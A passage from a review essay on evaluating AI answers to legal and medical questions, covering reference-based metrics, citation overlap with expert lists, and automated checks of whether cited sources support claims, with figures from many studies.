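The sample is also small. If the 100 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.78 would run from about 0.69 to 0.85. They come from only 20 questions, so the real uncertainty is larger. With one expert per answer, the study cannot show how well two experts would have agreed. The questions and answers are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The researchers work for a legal publisher, and one of the five systems was their own version of Llama, trained on legal texts. There is no obvious sign that they favoured it, since the model judge gave its top overall mark to only 17% of that system's answers, compared with 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

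### Evidence from medicine

Medical studies have found weaker agreement on single answers. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics with expert ratings of answers to patients' questions about skin conditions, wounds and general health. On the three English datasets, Pearson correlations with the ratings were 0.13 to 0.22 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 to 0.39 for BERTScore. GPT-4o, which was given the reference answers when grading, reached 0.38 to 0.41. It was clearly better than BERTScore on wounds but no better on general health.

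GPT-4o's grades correlated better with the experts' when it had reference answers. On the skin questions, the average correlation was 0.42 with one reference answer and 0.18 with none, even though GPT-4o could see the patients' photographs. On the wound questions, the correlation rose steadily from 0.24 with no reference to 0.38 with three. Extra references did not help on the skin questions, possibly because the doctors' answers to them varied too much.

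Similarity metrics look more useful for ranking systems. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, collected answers from 28 systems to 100 questions from patients about a hospital stay, each with a reference answer written by clinicians. Three medical students rated all 2,800 answers after a physician had reviewed their first few ratings. The study ranked the systems by the students' ratings of whether each answer addressed the question. BERTScore's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.52 to 0.56 with the students' ranking, depending on how the study combined their ratings, and ROUGE-1's had a tau of 0.41 to 0.44.

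Soni and Demner-Fushman found a tau of 0.56 between BERTScore's ranking of systems and the students' ranking, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs of systems and disagreed on the other 22%. That is enough to separate strong systems from weak ones but not to choose between two close competitors, so the paper's description of the automated and human rankings as closely matched is generous.

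The result also depended on the reference. When Soni and Demner-Fushman replaced the clinicians' answers with the question and the essential sentences from the patient's medical notes, BERTScore's correlation became negative and BLEU's fell to about −0.39. Many poor answers had restated the notes without addressing the question, which raised their scores against the new reference. Similarity to the notes was, however, the better measure of whether an answer used the evidence in them.

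### Why the results differ

Word overlap did much better in *KoBLEX* (2025), a legal test built on Korean statutes, than in Yu and colleagues' study. The correlation with human scores was 0.61 for the F1 of shared words, 0.52 for BLEU and 0.32 for ROUGE-L.

| Study | What it compared | Word overlap | Best alternative shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 100 answers on American law | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.78 (DeCE) |
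| *KoBLEX* | Answers on Korean statutes | 0.32 to 0.61 | 0.85 (its own model-based metric) |
| Yim and colleagues | Medical answers in English | 0.13 to 0.22 (ROUGE-L) | 0.38 to 0.41 (GPT-4o) |
| Soni and Demner-Fushman | Rankings of 28 medical systems | 0.41 to 0.44 (ROUGE-1) | 0.52 to 0.56 (BERTScore) |

The last row is Kendall's tau and the others are Pearson correlations, so the rows are only roughly comparable. No study changed one condition at a time, but several differences probably matter.

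Tasks differ in how much freedom a good answer has in its wording. An answer based on particular statutes will often repeat their language, and the hospital answers had a limit of 75 words. An open question of American law leaves more freedom, because many cases may support the same point.

The range of quality also matters. The 28 hospital systems had overall automated scores from 23.8% to 48.5%, and a crude metric can detect such large differences more easily than those among the five large models that Yu and colleagues tested.

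Human graders may also have used the same reference as the metric. In Yim and colleagues' three Chinese datasets, the rater judged whether an answer was consistent with the references, and BERTScore matched or beat GPT-4o on two of the datasets. They attribute this to shorter answers, but the rater's instructions probably also helped. High agreement under these conditions partly shows that the metric and the grader were both measuring resemblance to the reference.

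Finally, the hospital figures and BLEU's early results in translation measure system-level agreement, which is usually higher than agreement on single answers.

### Similar text that gives no independent support

The closest match is sometimes the least useful. *What the Scores Miss* (2026) describes a drafting tool for British judges that searches about 4,000 judgments for sentences similar to the judge's own. Like BERTScore, the tool compares vectors, but it uses the judge's draft instead of a reference answer. The judge wants analogies, such as another court applying similar reasoning to a different dispute. The researchers graded 320 suggestions as analogies, and a legal expert corrected the grades.

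Suggestions with a similarity of 0.85 or more were often nearly word-for-word copies of the draft. A matching sentence may come from the judge's own earlier writing, a case the judge is already using, or a landmark decision that later courts often quote. It gives the judge no independent support. A list of near-copies is worse, because several courts quoting one passage can look as if they reached the same view separately.

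The researchers compared four versions of the tool. Ranking them by average similarity gave the same order as the expert's ranking, except that the top two were swapped. The expert's favourite averaged 0.654, slightly below the 0.669 of the expert's second choice. Average similarity was a fair guide to which version was better, but a high score on a single suggestion could mean either a good analogy or a copy.

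### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

Metrics that compare answers with a reference all penalise a correct answer that the reference's author did not think of. Suppose the reference for the trailer question says only that the company must keep paying and can seek a remedy only from the manufacturer. A better answer might add that a lessee can revoke its acceptance in narrow circumstances. The extra sentence would lower the answer's BLEU score because the sentence's words are not in the reference, and would lower the answer's DeCE precision because the reference does not support the claim.

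This probably affected Yu and colleagues' results. The model judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 the highest overall marks, 3.56 and 3.42 out of 4, but their median precision on DeCE was only about 0.42. If precision measured accuracy, more than half the claims in a typical answer would be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with those marks. More likely, many of the claims were correct but missing from the reference. Yu and colleagues accept that precision can be too low for this reason. Lists of cited authorities have the same problem, and it gets worse as systems become able to give more correct information that the reference's author didn't know.

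Even experts' answers score badly against other experts' answers. Yim and colleagues compared one doctor's answer to each wound question with two other doctors' answers. In English, the doctors' answers averaged 0.44 on ROUGE-L and 0.66 on BERTScore, and GPT-4o's scored slightly higher on both. Human experts, however, scored the doctors' answers at 0.98 and GPT-4o's at 0.86. The metric comparison somewhat favours GPT-4o, whose answers had three references to match instead of two, but an answer that other doctors accept should not score only 0.44 on ROUGE-L.

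A reference answer can also be wrong, and a correct answer then loses points for contradicting it. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test on hospital records, an emergency physician reviewed 241 records and rated only 44% of the reference answers fully correct. Mistakes in the references caused 63% of the cases in which the automatic grader wrongly rejected an answer.

Yu and colleagues suggest two ways to make references less restrictive. The grader could accept an unlisted case if it establishes the same rule as a listed one and is still good law in the right jurisdiction. Experts could also review claims that the metric often marks as unsupported and add the correct ones to the helpful part of the reference. This would gradually fill the gaps for common answers, but unusual correct answers would still lose points.

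## Counting the citations an answer shares with an expert's

Two lawyers can explain the trailer lease in different words, but if both rely on section 8.2A-407 of the Virginia Code, both will cite it, and a program can find the citation in either answer. Citation overlap therefore avoids most of the problems that differences in wording cause for BLEU and ROUGE. It also often requires no new expert work, because judges, teachers and regulators already publish lists of authorities.

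### Where the lists come from

Court opinions are the largest source of expert citations. *CLERC* (Hou, Weller and colleagues, 2024) is a test of legal research and writing built from 1.84 million American federal cases, which contain 20.7 million citations. In the writing task, a model receives an opinion up to a certain point and writes the next paragraph. A program then compares the model's citations with the judge's.

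Other lists come from people explaining the law. Al Zubaer and colleagues took theirs from the model solutions of a German exam course, which cite 52 provisions on average. *AQuAECHR* (Weidinger, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used guides in which the European Court of Human Rights summarises its own case law. A language model wrote questions that passages of the guides could answer, producing 1,116 question-answer pairs whose answers cite an average of 7.8 paragraphs. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected two EU regulators' public answers to 2,138 questions about banking and securities rules. Clinical guidelines could serve the same purpose in medicine, since they normally list the studies behind each recommendation.

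Programs can extract citations because lawyers write them in standard forms, but small gaps in a program can distort results. An older, widely used tool for German law recognises provisions marked "§" but not those marked "Art.", so it misses the constitution and much of Bavarian state law. An essay scored with it would have gained nothing by citing the constitution correctly. The tool found about 21 provisions per model solution, while the program that Al Zubaer and colleagues wrote found 52.

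American case law poses a different difficulty because one decision can have several citations. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested whether models could name the authorities cited in 1,000 American opinions. One of its reference lists gives the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Rodriguez v. United States* as "135 S. Ct. 1609". A program that compares only the text of citations would mark the same decision's other citation, "575 U.S. 348", as wrong. The test's matching rule accepts a citation that contains a listed one, or the reverse, so adding the case name does no harm. Taken literally, the rule would also accept the wrong citation "392 U.S. 104" for "392 U.S. 1", which is on another list. A language model applies the rule, so this mistake may not occur in practice.

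### Precision, recall and F1

The formulas are the same as for claims, with authorities in their place:

precision = shared authorities / authorities in the answer

recall = shared authorities / authorities on the expert's list

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the expert's answer to the trailer question cites five sections of the Virginia Code: 8.2A-103, 8.2A-209, 8.2A-212, 8.2A-213 and 8.2A-407. An AI system's answer cites four: 8.2A-103, 8.2A-209, 8.2A-407 and 8.2A-517. The two answers share three citations, so precision is 3/4 = 0.75, recall is 3/5 = 0.60 and F1 is 0.67.

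Some studies instead use Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of shared authorities by the number of distinct authorities across both answers. Here that is 3/6 = 0.50. Jaccard overlap ranks individual answers in the same order as F1 but gives lower scores, so evaluators cannot compare a Jaccard score from one study with an F1 score from another.

Like DeCE, the formula penalises correct additions. It treats section 8.2A-517, on revoking acceptance, the same as a section that does not exist. Hou and colleagues try to separate out invented authorities with a third measure, the citation false positive rate, which is the share of an answer's citations that appear neither on the list nor earlier in the opinion. They call these citations hallucinated, but the measure would also count a real case that the judge did not cite.

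Scores also depend heavily on what the system is given. When Hou and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages from the cases that the judge had cited, its recall was 90% and its precision 53%. Without those passages, the figures were 3% and 8%. The higher recall mostly shows that GPT-4o could copy citations from its prompt.

### Exact matches, equivalents and weights

An evaluator has to decide how exact a match must be. Al Zubaer and colleagues compare whole provisions, so an essay can cite the wrong paragraph of the right article and still get credit. Rakhmasari and colleagues calculate one F1 score for regulations and another for the articles within them. Weidinger and colleagues designed a stricter test, in which a citation must match the numbered paragraph of a judgment.

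*Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA* (Elganayni and Saleh, 2026) shows how much scores depend on whether equivalent authorities get credit. Two small models answered all 1,116 of the human rights questions. Their F1 scores were only 8.9 and 9.9 out of 100 when citations had to match the exact paragraphs. The same answers scored 54.7 and 50.3 on a measure that credits equivalent authorities, in which an entailment model checks whether any passage the answer cites implies what each listed passage says. The court repeats its general principles in many judgments, so a different paragraph can often support the same point. Some of the gap may also come from the entailment model accepting passages that don't support the point.

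Giving credit for equivalent citations can change which system looks best. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long documents such as financial filings, where a figure in a chart often appears again in the text or the summary. They examined 200 questions from a test in which systems cite passages from a set of 15. In 28% of the questions, a passage missing from the answer key by itself established a required fact.

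The study then rescored 91 systems. In the new scoring, an unlisted passage counts as correct if it states the same fact as a listed one, and a system no longer loses recall for leaving out a listed passage whose facts it has already covered. The average F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.60. Among the 65 most competitive systems, 11% of pairs changed order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a version of Qwen2.5 that the test's creators had trained rose from 20th to 4th.

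Much of the change probably comes from repetition in the answer key. In 46% of the questions, some listed passages repeated each other, so systems that cited every copy scored higher under the original method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited almost five passages per question, while the trained Qwen models cited two or fewer. A language model identified the equivalent passages, and two human reviewers checked a sample. They confirmed the model's findings in 13 of the 15 questions where it had found equivalents, and they found equivalents it had missed in 2 of the 15 where it had found none.

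Equivalence is harder to establish in law. Two passages that give the same profit figure are interchangeable, but two cases that state the same rule may not be, because one may come from a higher court or bind the courts of a different state. Yuan and colleagues found that even for financial filings and similar documents, neither searching for the answer's text nor prompting two open models reproduced the sets of equivalent passages. A lawyer would probably have to be paid to list the equivalents.

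Evaluators can also weight authorities by importance. Weighted recall is the total weight of the shared authorities divided by the total weight of the expert's list. In the trailer example, section 8.2A-407 decides whether the company must keep paying, so an expert might give it a weight of 3 and the other four sections a weight of 1 each. An answer that cites everything except 8.2A-407 has an ordinary recall of 0.80 but a weighted recall of 4/7, or 0.57. Lists taken from opinions and exam solutions have no weights, but the number of times the author cites each authority is a rough substitute.

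### Overlap and essay scores in German public law

Citation overlap closely matched essay scores in the November 2026 study by Al Zubaer and colleagues, in which 32 AI systems wrote essays on 81 exam-style cases. The systems had no search tool, and the case facts cited only about four provisions, so the systems had to recall nearly all the law. For each essay, a program calculated the Jaccard overlap between the provisions it cited and those in the model solution.

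Across the 32 systems, average overlap and average essay score had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.98). Only three systems differed by more than five places between the two rankings. Claude Opus 5 led both, with an overlap of 39.6% and an essay score of 76.4 out of 100, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 36.5% and 67.1. DeepSeek V4 Flash was third with 22.2% and 43.8. The bottom nine systems all had overlaps below 9%.

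The systems lost overlap mostly by omitting provisions. Average precision was 0.56, but average recall was only 0.16, because an essay cited 14.5 provisions on average and a model solution cited 52. Even if all 14.5 had appeared in the model solution, recall would have been only about 0.28. Overlap in this test therefore largely measures how much of the relevant law an essay covers.

The correlation of 0.94 is weaker evidence of validity than it looks. AI models, not examiners, scored the essays. They compared each essay with the same model solution that supplied the list of provisions, and they were instructed to check the statutory citations. That alone would produce some correlation between the two measures.

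The systems also varied greatly in ability, which makes them easy to rank, as with the 28 hospital systems. At the system level, essay scores had a correlation of 0.92 with how accurately a system could recite named provisions, 0.85 with a general index of model capability, and 0.71 even with answer length.

### Raising the overlap

If citing the right provisions made essays good, giving systems those provisions should improve their essays considerably. Al Zubaer and colleagues tested this with seven of the systems. They searched a database of federal and Bavarian law in eight ways and put the results in each system's prompt. They measured each search by its recall, the share of the provisions in the model solutions that it found.

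Recall varied almost threefold between search methods. It ranged from 3.5% to 9.6% among searches that returned ten passages, where the maximum possible was about 19%, and from 8.5% to 23.9% among those that returned fifty. Essay scores changed much less. The largest gain over no search was 4.1 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and three of the seven systems did not improve significantly with any method. One common method lowered Mistral Small 3.2's score by 2.5 points.

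The researchers then skipped the search and supplied the full text of the provisions that the model solution cites, 91% of which were in the database. This added between 2 and 6 points. The method cannot be used in practice because it requires the expert's answer, but it shows the most that a perfect search of this database could achieve.

| System | Share of the listed provisions that its essays cite: alone | With the provisions supplied | Essay score: alone | With the provisions supplied |
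|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25.9% | 41.4% | 43.8 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 30.6% | 32.9 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.6% | 40.6% | 30.6 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 17.1% | 36.6% | 30.6 | 35.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.0% | 35.6% | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| Magistral Small | 11.4% | 19.8% | 23.3 | 25.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.7% | 19.3% | 22.0 | 25.2 |

With the provisions in its prompt, Qwen3-Next cited 40.6% of the listed provisions, far more than DeepSeek V4 Flash cited from memory. Its essays still scored 11 points lower than DeepSeek's, so an evaluator comparing the two by citations would have chosen the wrong model.

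In further tests, three of the systems received the names of the provisions without their text, and their scores changed by between −0.2 and 0.6 points. The modest gains therefore came from the text of the law rather than from the list of what to cite. The text of only the ten most-cited provisions produced between two thirds and nearly all of the full gain. This somewhat supports weighting authorities by how often the expert cites them, although the experiment did not test a weighted score.

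Elganayni and Saleh found a similar pattern in human rights law. Their systems first retrieved 50 passages, then a small additional model, trained to prefer passages whose removal would change the system's answer most, chose ten of them for the prompt. Compared with choosing passages by similarity to the question, this method raised the score for equivalent citations by 6.7 points for one system and 5.7 for the other. Three measures of how well the answers matched the reference, including ROUGE-L and BERTScore, rose by less than half a point. No lawyer read the answers, and these crude measures could miss a real improvement, but they show no sign of a large one.

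Citation overlap can therefore help identify strong systems, even though raising it does little to make a system stronger. A system that knows the law well tends to both cite the right provisions and apply them correctly. Supplying the provisions improves the citations much more than the application, just as a drug can improve a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test result, without making patients live longer. Overlap is safest for comparing systems that have the same access to sources, because when only one has a good search tool, much of the difference in overlap may come from the tool.

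### How far the expert's list is the right list

Chen and colleagues gave 21 models short questions that a language model had written from the facts of real cases, in the style of a lawyer's request. Without a search tool, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 score of 6.8 out of 100 against the authorities in the court's opinion. When the question named two to four of the authorities and asked for the rest, the best score was 6.4.

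Models struggle to remember exact case citations, though newer ones may do better. But the task would also be hard for a lawyer. The questions were about 60 to 100 words long, and a court's citations depend on the parties' arguments and on procedural points that such a short question leaves out. For one question, about a warrantless car search in New Jersey, the court cited more than a dozen authorities. The models also had to answer within 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. The best system in the German study reached an average Jaccard overlap of 40% from memory, which corresponds to an F1 of about 57, but the German systems had no length limit and mainly had to cite statutes, which are far fewer than court decisions.

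Chen and colleagues accept that a court's list is not the only correct one. Their reviewers sorted a sample of the unlisted authorities that models had cited into four groups: invented authorities, real ones with a wrong citation, real ones that did not answer the question, and real ones that might be relevant. F1 treats all four groups alike, as does the study's "misleading answer rate", the share of low-scoring answers that name a specific authority instead of admitting uncertainty. That rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models, but some of the authorities those answers cited may have been real and relevant.

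*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) raises the more basic possibility that an expert's choice of citations is partly arbitrary. The researchers repeatedly showed eleven models a random set of 30 papers, drawn from 120 on one topic in machine learning. The titles and abstracts were real, but the authors and years were false, and the models could not see citation counts. The models had to write a short review or position piece citing no more than ten of the 30. Eight experts chose papers from 53 of the 120 sets shown to the models.

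Models from all three companies strongly preferred the same papers, and any two models shared about twice as many citations as chance would produce. The experts shared about three citations with each leading model, which is what random selection would give. The researchers also split each selector's choices into two halves and checked whether the same papers were popular in both. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.95 for the models and 0.03 for the experts as a group. The models had an advantage because they had completed all 120 sets, but a standard adjustment for the experts' smaller number of sets would still leave the models' correlations at roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

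Legal citations are probably not this arbitrary, though if they were, overlap with one expert's list would be mostly luck. All 120 papers were plausible choices on a broad topic, whereas a lawyer who answers the trailer question has to address section 8.2A-407. The human evidence is also limited, since one expert completed 41 of the 53 sets. The finding is more relevant to citations a lawyer can choose freely, such as one of many cases that support a settled rule. An evaluator can measure this freedom by having a second expert answer some of the questions and calculating the overlap between the two experts' citations.

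The models' similar choices are a reason not to let a model draft the reference list. Other models would score well against that list because they tend to cite the same sources, whether or not those sources are good choices. As more systems came to cite the same sources, their scores would also differ less.

### Errors that overlap cannot detect

An answer can cite exactly the right authorities and still be wrong. If an answer to the trailer question cited all five sections but concluded that the company could stop paying, its F1 would be 1.

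Hou and colleagues describe a less obvious example from a dispute over employee benefit funds. The judge cited *Kayes v. Pacific Lumber Co.* to show that being a corporate officer did not protect a man from liability for misusing the funds' money. Llama 3 8B, asked to write the same paragraph, cited the same page of the case but attached it to a definition of a fiduciary, a person with control over a fund's money. The opinion had already given that definition, so the sentence added nothing. The citation still earned full credit because overlap does not measure whether a citation supports the point it is attached to.

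Citation overlap also cannot show that an authority has lost its force, and an old list can reward answers that still rely on it. The collection that Hou and colleagues used ends in September 2021. Federal opinions from that period often cite *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, under which courts deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Against a list from an older opinion, an answer written today would gain points for relying on *Chevron* and lose points for correctly citing *Loper Bright*. The same problem arises when a legislature amends a statute but keeps its section number.

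The list also does not show which side each authority supports. The case documents in the same collection combine majority, concurring and dissenting opinions, so a list that a program extracts from a whole document can include cases that only the dissenting judge found persuasive. A majority may also cite a case to explain why it does not apply.

Citing law from the wrong jurisdiction usually lowers the score, but not by the right amount. Maryland's version of the Uniform Commercial Code has a section 2A-407 on finance leases. An answer that cited it for the Virginia trailers would lose as much precision as one that cited an invented section, though the first mistake is probably much less harmful because the two states' rules are similar. In other areas of law, a neighbouring state's rule may be the opposite of the rule in the client's state. A program that accepts partial matches might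 count the Maryland citation as correct, since "2A-407" is part of Virginia's "8.2A-407".

Despite these gaps, overlap can expose a problem that model judges miss. Rakhmasari and colleagues trained versions of a small Llama model in several ways and tested them on 100 new questions about EU financial rules. The version trained to imitate good answers received the highest marks from three model judges but had the lowest citation F1. Its answers were longer and contained three times as many citations, most of which Rakhmasari and colleagues describe as unsupported. They conclude that the judges scored answers with more citations as more careful. The low F1 was a useful warning, but it shows only that the regulators had not cited the same provisions. Someone would have to look up the extra citations to find out whether they were real and relevant.

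## Checking whether the cited sources support the answer

Checking a citation can involve finding out whether the source exists, opens, supports the statement attached to it, is a good source, and is still in force. Programs do the first two checks well and the third with mixed success, but they can only find indirect evidence for the last two.

| Check | What a program can do | What still needs an expert |
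|---|---|---|
| Exists | Search a database of cases, statutes or papers | Trace genuine sources that the database lacks |
| Opens | Request the page | Very little |
| Supports the statement | Search for quoted words and estimate whether the passage implies the statement | Judge analogies and what a court actually decided |
| Is a good source | Look for an author, a date and disclosures | Judge a study's design or a court's authority |
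| Is still in force | Look up warnings in a commercial legal database | Decide which points of an old case survive |

### From finding a source to relying on it

Newer models still invent citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. They counted a citation as invented if it matched no real case or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name. The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

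A database search identifies most invented cases, but it can also make real ones look invented. The test by Liu and colleagues included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, does not find. A checking system built on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, and one built on GPT-5 flagged 25%.

Web links are easier to check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 5% to 18% of the links AI systems cited did not open, depending on the system. Models with a link-checking tool could cut that share to under 1%.

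AI answers often cite real sources that do not fully support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on open biomedical questions, a model judge checked 4,649 citations to real sources. It rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as citing the wrong paper. A second judge put the wrong-paper share at 10.6%.

Models often mistake a source on the right topic for one that supports the statement. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from American court opinions and briefs and changed either the case or only the page number. Fourteen model configurations, which received the text of the cited page, caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught only 37% to 61% in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

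In one example, a passage quoted a securities case as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". The substituted page was about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed a made-up sentence to the page. Of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted as sources for direct quotations, 92% did not contain the quoted words, so an ordinary text search should have caught most of them.

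Stricter instructions helped the models catch more wrong pages but also made them reject more valid citations. With the original instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms, rejecting 4% of valid citations in opinions, but it missed almost two thirds of the wrong pages. Verma tested only whether the page supports the statement. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that legal support also depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case.

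Programs judge the quality of a source mostly by its presentation. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) had a program score health pages on markers such as a qualified author, a visible date and a disclosure statement. The program agreed with human coders on 84% of judgements, but its scores barely correlated with how well the answers citing those pages met physicians' criteria (−0.05 for one set of markers and 0.10 for the other).

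Commercial legal databases flag overruled cases, but an answer can rely on overruled law even when the case it cites has no flag. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer on abortion law from the research tool Lexis+ AI. The answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned and Lexis marked with a positive symbol. But it relied on that opinion's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

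### How an entailment classifier decides

To check support on a large scale, evaluators often have an entailment model estimate the probability that a passage implies a statement. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier of this kind, HallOumi, to check Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program treats each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and splits it into sentences. It drops headings, disclaimers and other text that makes no factual claim.
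2. It divides every page cited for that statement into overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens, or roughly 1,200 words.
3. HallOumi compares each sentence with each window. The sentence passes if any one window gives it a probability of at least 0.5.
4. The statement counts as supported if at least half of its factual sentences pass.

The last step is lenient. If a bullet point names a drug in one sentence and gives the dose in the next, it passes even if no source mentions the dose. The third step can be too strict, because a sentence fails if its evidence is split between two pages.

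Two coders checked 100 statements by hand, each taking a different set. HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 statements that they considered supported, so its sensitivity was 76.1%. It rejected 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported, a specificity of 90.9%. These error rates make it possible to correct the overall result. If the true share of supported statements is p, the classifier will on average report:

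observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

HallOumi classified 47.1% of the checkable statements in the Overviews as supported. The corrected share is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 56.7%.

The correction improves the estimate of the overall share but does not show which individual verdicts were wrong. The corrected estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval (45.3% to 68.6%) because the error rates come from only 100 statements. The correction assumes that HallOumi's error rates are the same on the other statements and that the coders, who had no clinical training, were right.

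### Support and accuracy in Google's AI Overviews

Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and received Overviews for 3,481 of them. The usable Overviews contained 24,060 statements, but HallOumi could score only 12,175 of them. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Most of the rest were headings or conversational text, and some cited pages that the program could not read.

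For example, when a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages included that instruction. An earlier audit of non-medical Overviews found only 11% of claims unsupported, but it used simpler questions and a different model to check the claims, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

GPT-4.1 then graded each Overview against HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. On average, the Overviews earned 39.3% of the available points for accuracy and completeness. The correlation between an Overview's score and its share of supported statements was 0.01, or 0.06 when the study used only short, single questions. The 320 Overviews without citations averaged 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

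Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The web pages may be out of date or disagree with medical consensus, so an answer can follow them faithfully and still lose points. Google's Gemini model may rely mainly on its training and make little use of the pages. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for matching citations. Agnoli and colleagues did not compare Gemini's answers with and without search, which would be necessary to tell these explanations apart.

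The study's measures of support and accuracy probably also weakened the correlation. Each Overview had only about four checkable statements, and HallOumi disagreed with the coders on 19 of the 100 statements they checked, so the support rate for a single Overview is very rough. This could hide a weak relationship, though probably not a strong one. A more basic problem is that 89% of the accuracy points the Overviews lost were for missing content, which checking the statements in an answer cannot detect. Correlating support with false statements alone would be a fairer test of whether support predicts accuracy.

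The comparison with uncited Overviews is also hard to interpret. Google left out citations more often on high-risk questions, where scores were higher on average, and on complex questions, where scores were lower than on simple ones.

The grades have limits too, because a model applied the rubrics. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. But the evidence covers only the 34 criteria that HealthBench reuses across questions, and about 85% of the criteria in the Overviews study were specific to one question. The HealthBench questions are also longer than typical searches, and their rubrics were designed for somewhat longer answers than Google gives.

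### Support and correctness in a dermatology assistant

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study of physicians, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found a strong association between whether the sources supported an answer and whether the answer was correct. They built an assistant called CORA, which retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then uses a language model, Llama 4 Scout, to answer a multiple-choice question from those passages.

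Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions on their own. After each one, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question again.

Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. When most of them thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time (143 of 154). Otherwise it was correct 65.8% of the time (25 of 38). Rejecting the answers without support would have removed 13 of CORA's 24 wrong answers, but also 25 correct ones. The other 11 wrong answers appeared to have support.

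The two studies differed in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | AI Overviews | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged support | HallOumi | Physicians who had seen the answer |
| Where the sources came from | The open web | Guidelines and a textbook |
| Measure of support | Share of checkable statements | At least one passage supporting the answer |
| Measure of correctness | Points on a rubric, graded by GPT-4.1 | Choosing the correct option |

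The measures of correctness may explain much of the difference. In a multiple-choice question, the claim that needs support is the answer. An Overview can support several minor statements well and still omit the warning the patient most needs.

Finding evidence was also easier for CORA than for Google's system, which had to search the open web for everything. Chanda and colleagues drew the questions from the 45% of their collection for which the retrieval system classified the information it found as sufficient.

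The physicians' own knowledge may also have strengthened the association. They were told to judge support separately from correctness, but a dermatologist who thinks an answer is wrong will probably look harder for gaps in the passage cited for it. HallOumi's verdicts depended only on the text. To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers would need to change them one at a time, for example by having physicians and a classifier judge the same citations.

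Together, the studies suggest that support from the cited sources is a useful sign of correctness when the sources are reliable and the supported statement settles the question, but a poor sign when an answer makes many statements of unequal importance.

### Wrong answers that appear to have support

A wrong answer can do more harm when its citations seem to support it. In 48 of the decisions in the CORA study, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

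Perceived support also helped physicians accept good advice. When their first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, they switched to CORA's in 77% of cases where they saw support and 34% of cases where they did not.

The figures on wrong advice come from few cases, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference does not prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds, because a physician who was confident in the original answer may have been both more critical of CORA's citations and less willing to switch. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with supporting, merely relevant and contradictory evidence.

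They also argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. This goes too far, because a textbook or an exam's answer key can be wrong or out of date, and a physician who reads it carefully may still be misled. Evaluators should therefore report how often wrong answers appear to have support, since an overall support rate hides the errors that a reviewer is most likely to miss.

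### Checking statutes and precedents

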